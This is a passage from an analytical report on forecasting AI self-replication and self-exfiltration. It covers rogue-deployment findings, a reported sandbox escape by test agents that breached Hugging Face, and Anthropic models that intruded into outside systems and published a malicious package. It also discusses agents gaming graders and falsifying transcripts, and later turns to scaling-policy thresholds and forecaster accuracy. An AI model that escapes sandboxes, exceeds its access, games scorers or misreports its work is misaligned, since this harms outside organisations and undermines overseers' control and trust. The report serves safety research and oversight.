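One response is to study what models do inside the companies that build them, as well as their test scores. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

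METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on evidence that includes six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

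A rogue deployment doesn't require self-exfiltration, because the agents can keep using the developer's own servers. METR's conclusion is therefore about an easier task than the one in most replication tests, although the agents would have to succeed against real staff and monitoring. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

### The breach of Hugging Face

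Two months later, in July, agents running OpenAI's ExploitGym test broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but much less than an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

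The agents found previously unknown security flaws and used them to reach the internet. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI also found that agents had gained administrator access to parts of its own research systems. Palisade's servers and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a successful attack on a real company is stronger evidence about real-world hacking than either test.

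The breach is much weaker evidence about persistence. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, three days after the main attack ended. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and stopped the evaluation soon after it began to investigate. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This fits METR's judgement that agents could not withstand an active investigation. The breach provides little evidence about stealth, because the agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and made little attempt to deceive people.

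OpenAI's description of the intrusion at Hugging Face says the agents obtained credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, among other things. It doesn't mention any model copying its own weights. By the end of July, OpenAI had shut down the research models and locked away their weights, although it didn't find one remaining version until 29 July. By Leike's rule of thumb, the models had stayed under their developer's control. Still, an agent with administrator access to a developer's research systems has made progress on Leike's third route to self-exfiltration, which is exploiting security holes in the servers.

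OpenAI had repeated warnings that its agents might break out, which came from incidents during training and testing rather than from test scores. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had noticed some of the disallowed access. On 26 June agents took over the server from which they were supposed to install software. An alarm went off the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The first successful escape came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a log of attempted escapes would have been a useful forecasting tool.

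Scores on ExploitGym would have been a poor guide in any case. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model tested by OpenAI has solved, and at least some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task can't earn a point honestly, however capable it is, and agents with such tasks did much of the work of breaking into a real company. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%, and a forecaster who expected scores to level off at 100% would think much progress remained.

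The test also measured agents one at a time, but METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent could also start from what earlier agents had discovered and posted, much as a single agent might keep its progress after a failure instead of starting over. In the four-step example from *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, keeping progress raised the chance of success by a factor of about 40,000. The paper's formulas are for a single agent, and the real effect here is unknown, but multiplying an isolated agent's success rate by the number of agents could badly underestimate what a group can do.

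### Anthropic's four incidents

In four of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Claude models, each acting alone, gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July and the fourth later. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

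Mythos 5's run is the most relevant to replication, because the model had to obtain an account on an outside service. It needed an email address to sign up, and first looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could get one. It didn't manage to pay for a number, so it switched to a free email service. It then opened an account with PyPI, the public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. METR's 2023 agents had often failed to create accounts. A test that gave credit only for obtaining money would have recorded a failure at the first step. Højmark and colleagues found the same error when agents reached an answer by a route that the milestones didn't include.

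Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing did not warn it of misalignment this severe. Earlier reports on its models had described milder versions of the same behaviour, but the testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. This gap concerns the models' conduct and is separate from whether the tests had measured their hacking ability correctly.

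The episode was harder to interpret because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that belief as the explanation for the model's behaviour. It later re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

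Anthropic does not describe any copying of weights in its summary of the four incidents. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, and in some cases the models tried to stop. AISI reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident.

Counts of incidents are also lower bounds. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing the fourth case, which dates from January 2026. Anthropic came across those transcripts only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A forecaster relying on public reports would have dated the first such incident to April instead of January.

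### When tests overstate ability

The ExploitGym test could also have made the agents look more capable than they were. To pass a task, an agent has to submit a secret piece of text, called a flag, as proof that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. The agents wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they kept looking for a way around that check. If they had submitted the flags, they would have received credit for attacks that may be impossible.

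Training can make this error grow. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the attack, and that most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's file history. A later model could then score higher than an earlier one because it cheats more, and the difference would appear as progress on a trend line. Reading the transcripts helps but isn't a complete check. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

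Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Simplified environments, such as servers with one easy flaw, remove obstacles that a real attempt would meet. Fine-tuning, the best way to reveal a hidden ability, may also add an ability that the model didn't have. Greenblatt and colleagues could rule this out only because they had put the hidden ability in the model themselves. If a developer fine-tunes a model on records of successful replications and the model then replicates, the developer can't be sure whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

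### How the errors move a projected date

An error that is the same for every model is fairly easy to allow for. If every model's measured time horizon is half its true one, any projected date is one doubling time too late, and if it is twice the true one, the date is one doubling time too early.

An error that changes from one model to the next also distorts the estimated rate of progress, which can matter much more. Suppose testers measure a horizon of 1 hour for one model and 4 hours for its successor a year later. They conclude that the horizon doubles every six months and will reach 32 hours in another 18 months. The table shows how far off these conclusions would be if some of the measurements were wrong by a factor of two.

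| Error in the measurements | True horizons | True doubling time | Months until 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 4 hours | 6 months | 18 |
| Both models understated | 2 and 8 hours | 6 months | 12 |
| Only the newer model understated | 1 and 8 hours | 4 months | 8 |
| Only the older model understated | 2 and 4 hours | 12 months | 36 |
| Both models overstated | 0.5 and 2 hours | 6 months | 24 |
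| Only the newer model overstated | 1 and 2 hours | 12 months | 48 |

Understating ability can make a forecast date too early or too late. If testers underestimated only the older model, perhaps because they have since learned to write better scaffolding, some of the apparent progress comes from better testing, and the true date is later than forecast. Impossible tasks and budgets that are too small have the opposite effect, because they hold back the strongest models most. Cheating that becomes more common with training produces the result in the last row.

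The evidence from 2026 includes some causes of error that make test results too low and others that make them too high. Nobody has measured their relative size for replication, so a forecaster can't assume that they cancel out. The best available remedy is to retest older models with the same scaffolding, budgets and checks for cheating as the newest one, as METR did for 14 models when it changed its tasks. This removes error that comes from the testers' methods, but not error that comes from the models, such as a greater tendency to cheat or a greater ability to benefit from a large budget. A safety buffer sized for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

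## How expert forecasts have compared with results

Human forecasters can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a flawed test or a likely fall in investment. These adjustments may not make a forecast more accurate, so forecasts need to be compared with results where those are known. Much of the forecasters' record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys subject experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions.

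### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to four of the AI results.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
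|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 using the experts'. But a burst of progress in language models would have made all four more likely. If a single cause decided all four, the chance of them happening together would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasts were poor on either assumption, but they may reflect one large error instead of four.

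The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Correcting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made this one worse.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The rules might do worse on an ability that appears abruptly. The institute also found almost no correlation between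 accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores do little to show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust.

### A virology result expected after 2030

In a later study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year. The participants also considered 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. In one, a model matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert raised the risk to 1.5% a year for that scenario, which most participants did not expect until after 2030.

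According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared models with human experts only after seeing these answers, and found that models had already crossed the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, gives the result as of April 2025 and says that some of the abilities arrived in the months after the survey. The two accounts are consistent because "already" refers to the time of the comparison. METR added o3 to its public list of time horizons on 16 April 2025.

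The researchers got their result in April 2025, but an earlier model might have passed if anyone had tested it. The participants' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and they may have been forecasting something that had already happened. The threshold is also slightly ambiguous, because the institute's chart of the forecasts refers to the date when AI would outperform the best of five teams, while its summary says that o3 could match a group of top virologists.

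### A laboratory trial in which AI helped less than expected

Experts have also expected too much of AI. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had eight weeks, all the materials and very little instruction. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

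| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The second result corresponds to about four people out of 77. With so few successes, the true rate could be as high as about 13% (at 95% confidence), which is still below the superforecasters' median and less than half the median for the whole sample. Most forecasters also overestimated how well the internet-only group would do, so part of the error was unrelated to AI. But they expected language models to roughly double the success rate, and the trial found no significant difference between the groups.

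The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' forecasts about AI were further from the results than the experts' were, so neither experts nor superforecasters have been reliably more accurate.

In the two biological studies, forecasters underestimated how well a model would answer questions about experiments but overestimated how much models would help people carry them out. Two studies with different participants can't establish a rule, but if self-replication followed the same pattern, experts would expect models to pass a replication test later than they do, and to replicate against real defences earlier than they can.

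After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for later trials. Their median forecast for the success rate of novices with language models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since one trial of 2025 models provides little evidence about how fast the effect will grow.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open,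 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

That passed the public's median forecast but fell 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so none has a final score yet. Still, within three weeks of the survey's launch, METR's figures had shown most of the growth that the experts expected over more than eight months.

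The experts' median of 3.4 hours was close to the 3.7 hours implied by METR's slowest trend, which doubles every 196 days. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December requires a doubling time of about 216 days. METR's 131-day trend leads to 5.8 hours and its 89-day trend to nearly 11. (METR fitted these trends to 50% horizons, but it reports very similar ones at 80%.) The experts' forecast makes sense if they expected the recent acceleration to stop.

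Their longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. At 216 days per doubling, a model would reach it in the autumn of 2027. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, it would double only once every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect this, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing their answers. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, which fits their shorter forecast better.

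METR's tasks are now too easy for the newest models, so METR may not publish a higher 80% time horizon by December. The forecasts of about 3.5 hours would then appear accurate regardless of what the models can do.

### Forecasters who were wrong in both directions

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. When METR released its results for GPT-5 that August, the forum commenter tdko noted in *tdko's shortform* that one of the scenario's curves, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was 27 minutes. In the scenario, models also score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, but the best actual score by then was about 75%, and Opus 4.5 was still four points short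 of 85% in November.

Progress then outpaced the same forecasters' expectations. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland write that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Both had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend than the old set. Part of the revision therefore came from a change in the measurement. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks a model needs to automate coding, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings his date forward by about six months.

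Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, changed his mind in a similar way. At the start of 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). According to a later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He thought these two results on their own were a weak reason to update, since some models will always be large jumps, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again.

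METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 was another surprise. Zvi writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR estimated a factor of about 2, but its range included 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast could still be about right. Zvi puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the scenario that had predicted faster progress on benchmarks in 2025 than actually occurred.

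Someone who updates on each new model will move back and forth if progress is uneven, so these revisions don't show that the forecasters were careless. But a developer who consulted the same people in August 2025 and again in spring 2026 would have received noticeably different dates, and if it had based a safety plan on the first dates, it would have had less time than it expected.

### Why so few forecasts have a fair score

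Scoring date forecasts early is misleading because only the milestones that have already arrived can be counted. Suppose experts predict that ten milestones will arrive in 2030, but five arrive in 2027 and five in 2035. Anyone who scores the forecasts in 2028 would see only the five early arrivals and conclude that experts consistently expect progress to be too slow. The biological risk study has this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had reached one of the study's abilities and probably a second, but most experts had predicted dates between 2030 and 2040. If some abilities take until 2045, nobody can count those errors for many years. The laboratory trial avoids this problem because it ended after eight weeks regardless of the results.

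The answers to other questions depend on somebody's opinion. One question from 2022 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP asks its panellists whether more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

Predictions about other people's judgements are easy to misread. If a panellist predicts that 60% of the panel will choose one description of AI progress, they may expect the panel to be divided, or they may think there is a 60% chance that nearly everyone will choose it. An early LEAP question about AI progress scenarios led to this kind of error, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics explained the mistake, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

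A forecast with a numerical threshold can still be ambiguous if the test changes. The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* may end without a result if METR's mid-2025 estimates change. According to a comment there, METR staff in a rough poll gave on average a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would be above 16 hours at the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would be above 32. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 32 hours, so they can't settle the second forecast.

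The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon falls from about 50 minutes with automatic grading to about 8 minutes with the maintainers' judgement. This difference of more than two and a half doublings is enough to make the same forecast much too slow under automatic grading and much too fast under the maintainers' judgement.

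Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. LEAP's three groups gave nearly the same answer for the end of 2026, but many panellists had probably seen the same METR chart. In the laboratory study, forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together after Parry and colleagues showed them the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The results were a good reason to converge, but some forecasters may simply have moved towards the group.

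### Forecasts of self-exfiltration itself

None of these scored questions was about whether or when a model would exfiltrate itself. They covered benchmarks and a laboratory trial, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to forecasting whether a model would get past a security team.

Metaculus' *Dates that Google reports an AI reached these machine learning R&D risk levels* (2025) asks when Google will first report that a system has reached its risk levels for automating or speeding up AI research. The forecasts were 11 February 2029 for the first autonomy level and 24 February 2029 for the first uplift level. Only six people had contributed, so the precise dates mean very little. The forecasts are also for Google's announcement, and a model could reach a level months before Google tests it or publishes the result.

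A question about self-exfiltration would have the same difficulty, and it would be worse because the developer might not notice the copy or might not disclose it. One of Anthropic's models intruded into an outside system in January 2026, and the company did not discover it until August. Years without a known case would also provide little evidence about which forecasters are better. Someone who puts the risk at 1% a year expects a 97% chance of three years without an escape, and someone who puts it at 5% expects an 86% chance. Three such years would favour the lower estimate only slightly, although one estimate is five times the other.

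## Can the crossing of a capability threshold be forecast?

A safety policy needs to warn the developer early enough to prepare, but it doesn't necessarily need a date for self-exfiltration. A threshold policy tries to provide this warning by naming a dangerous ability and committing the developer to have certain safeguards ready before any of its models has that ability. Each test then has to predict only whether a model could gain the ability before the next test.

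### Warning levels, buffers and testing intervals

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

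A model would reach ASL-3 if it either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "autonomous replication in the lab", which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It committed to pausing if it wasn't ready in time.

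Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how much scaling up would make a model dangerous, and gave this as its reason for testing periodically. In remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn, it described testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

The 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and another round every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also called for a safety buffer of about sixfold, so that the tests would trigger a warning for a model with a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one.

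Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 × 10^26 operations of effective compute, which puts the warning level at 10^26. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below 10^26 and gets no warning. The next test, at about 4 × 10^26, triggers the warning while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. The developer stops there and builds the safeguards. If it had let effective compute grow tenfold before testing again, the model would already be about 1.7 times past the danger point.

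The buffer is large enough as long as

r × g ≤ b

- r is the growth in effective compute between two tests.
- g is the factor by which the tests underrate the model, expressed as extra compute.
- b is the buffer.

With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (r = 4) and a sixfold safety buffer (b = 6), the gain from techniques the testers missed (g) can be at most 1.5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If the testers had overlooked one worth exactly 5, a model could pass one test without a warning and be over three times past the danger point by the next. Anthropic partly allowed for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of the training would give it the ability. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than that,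 but testers still can't apply techniques that haven't been invented yet.

A second difficulty is that the buffer is a ratio of compute, but a test produces a score, so someone has to work out what score a model with a sixth of the compute would get. This requires a scaling law for the ability, which is hard to obtain, as earlier sections showed. The table is based on the S-shaped curve from the work on hints and the assumption that a model at the danger point succeeds half the time.

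| Steepness of the curve (β₁, per tenfold increase in compute) | Success rate with a sixth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,400 |

Twenty attempts will probably reveal the ability in time if it rises gradually. But if it rises as steeply as in the last row, all 100 attempts at the warning level will almost certainly fail, and the developer will get no warning until the model is closer to the danger point.

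Palisade's replication test shows how a warning threshold could fail with real models. A developer that had set its threshold at a 17% success rate would have received no warning from testing Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 16% of runs. The next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81%. Tests during the training of Opus 4.6 might have caught the increase as it happened, but tests of finished models would have revealed it only afterwards.

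How long a buffer measured in compute lasts also depends on the pace of progress, which matters because safeguards take time to build. To illustrate ordinary progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, from three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient. At that rate, the fourfold interval lasts seven and a half months and the sixfold buffer nearly ten. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year, and the buffer lasts less than five months. The factor of 1.5 to spare in the worst case then lasts about five weeks.

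### How replication lost its threshold

In 2023, Anthropic expected that ASL-3 requirements might begin to apply within a year or two, which was a reasonable forecast. The company first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. By then, a model's ability to replicate itself no longer triggered those safeguards.

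Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous research, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Air and colleagues note in their paper on replication that this version made autonomous replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. The first version already contained one reason to give replication less weight, because its tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, and Anthropic conceded that this "limits the risk significantly".

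The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also relied more openly on judgement, because staff were to forecast informally whether further training and better elicitation would change the test results before the next full round. If a warning came too late, version 2.2 allowed temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the full ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

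Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds. Anthropic gives two reasons for the wider rewrite. The first is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptably low regardless of what its rivals do. The second is that Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. For most purposes, it has therefore replaced the fixed levels with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

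Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, still treats self-exfiltration as one of eight pathways by which a model could sabotage the company or others. But Anthropic no longer has to take any particular action when a model scores high on a replication test.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked model autonomy as a risk category. The highest level, Critical, covered a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or exfiltrate itself despite the security measures of the time. OpenAI would not continue developing a model that remained at that level after safeguards. It planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, for risks that could be severe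 but didn't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. To qualify for tracking, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. As Air and colleagues point out, replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a critical capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute. The February 2025 revision had no separate level for self-replication, but it kept levels for AI research and added levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to get around human control.

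| Policy | Status of replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | Half of the listed tasks triggers ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | Part of the Critical level, at which development stops |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | A critical capability level |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | A checkpoint |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | No separate level |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A research category |
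| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | No threshold, one pathway in the risk report |

All three companies downgraded replication in their policies within about 16 months, while test scores for it were rising quickly. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in the same month that the company released Opus 4.6. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and one can reasonably argue that replication matters mainly in combination with other abilities, such as hacking and deception, which the policies still cover. But anyone forecasting when a model will cross the replication threshold now has to define that threshold themselves.

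The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to forecast dangerous capabilities but doesn't guarantee a forecast for self-replication. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to divide each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what models can do, and to estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies, but the developer must explain its assumptions. The Code also asks for a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. However, signatories define the tiers themselves, so a company that doesn't include replication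 in its tiers doesn't have to forecast it.

### Anthropic's models of July 2026

The best evidence on whether anyone can tell that a model has crossed a threshold concerns AI research, not replication. Under version 3, Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition has several parts:

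- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in such a way that progress would probably accelerate further.

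Doubling the rate of AI progress through better algorithms alone would require tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the usual ninefold. If the computation used in training still only triples that year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would ordinarily take three years.

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged Opus 4.6 to be far from able to automate such work fully. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had answered "no", the sample would be too small to rule out that as many as 17% of staff would answer "yes" (at 95% confidence).

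In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It criticised the survey's size and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. A developer can't wait for that kind of evidence about self-exfiltration, because a model might already have escaped by the time of the first public report.

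Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary on ai.rud.is, says the rating for automated research is still low but given "with noticeably less conviction", because the best tests built on set tasks had saturated. Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to check, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors).

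METR answered on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's companion report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat.

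Anthropic and METR could not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic had all the data and METR had access to much of it for 11 weeks. This differs from a missed forecast in the usual sense because the models already existed.

### Why a crossing is hard to recognise

Measurement error can leave it unclear whether a threshold was crossed, even after the event. METR's estimate of the acceleration is 1.9-fold, but its confidence interval includes 2, so the acceleration may or may not have reached twofold. A replication threshold would have the same problem. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 380 independent runs, or 8 to 16 days of machine time at the speed of Palisade's agents. Ten successes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

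The definition also depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without help from AI. Nobody can observe this, and the last period without such help is further in the past each year. Anthropic must also forecast whether a doubling will occur and whether the trend would lead to more acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

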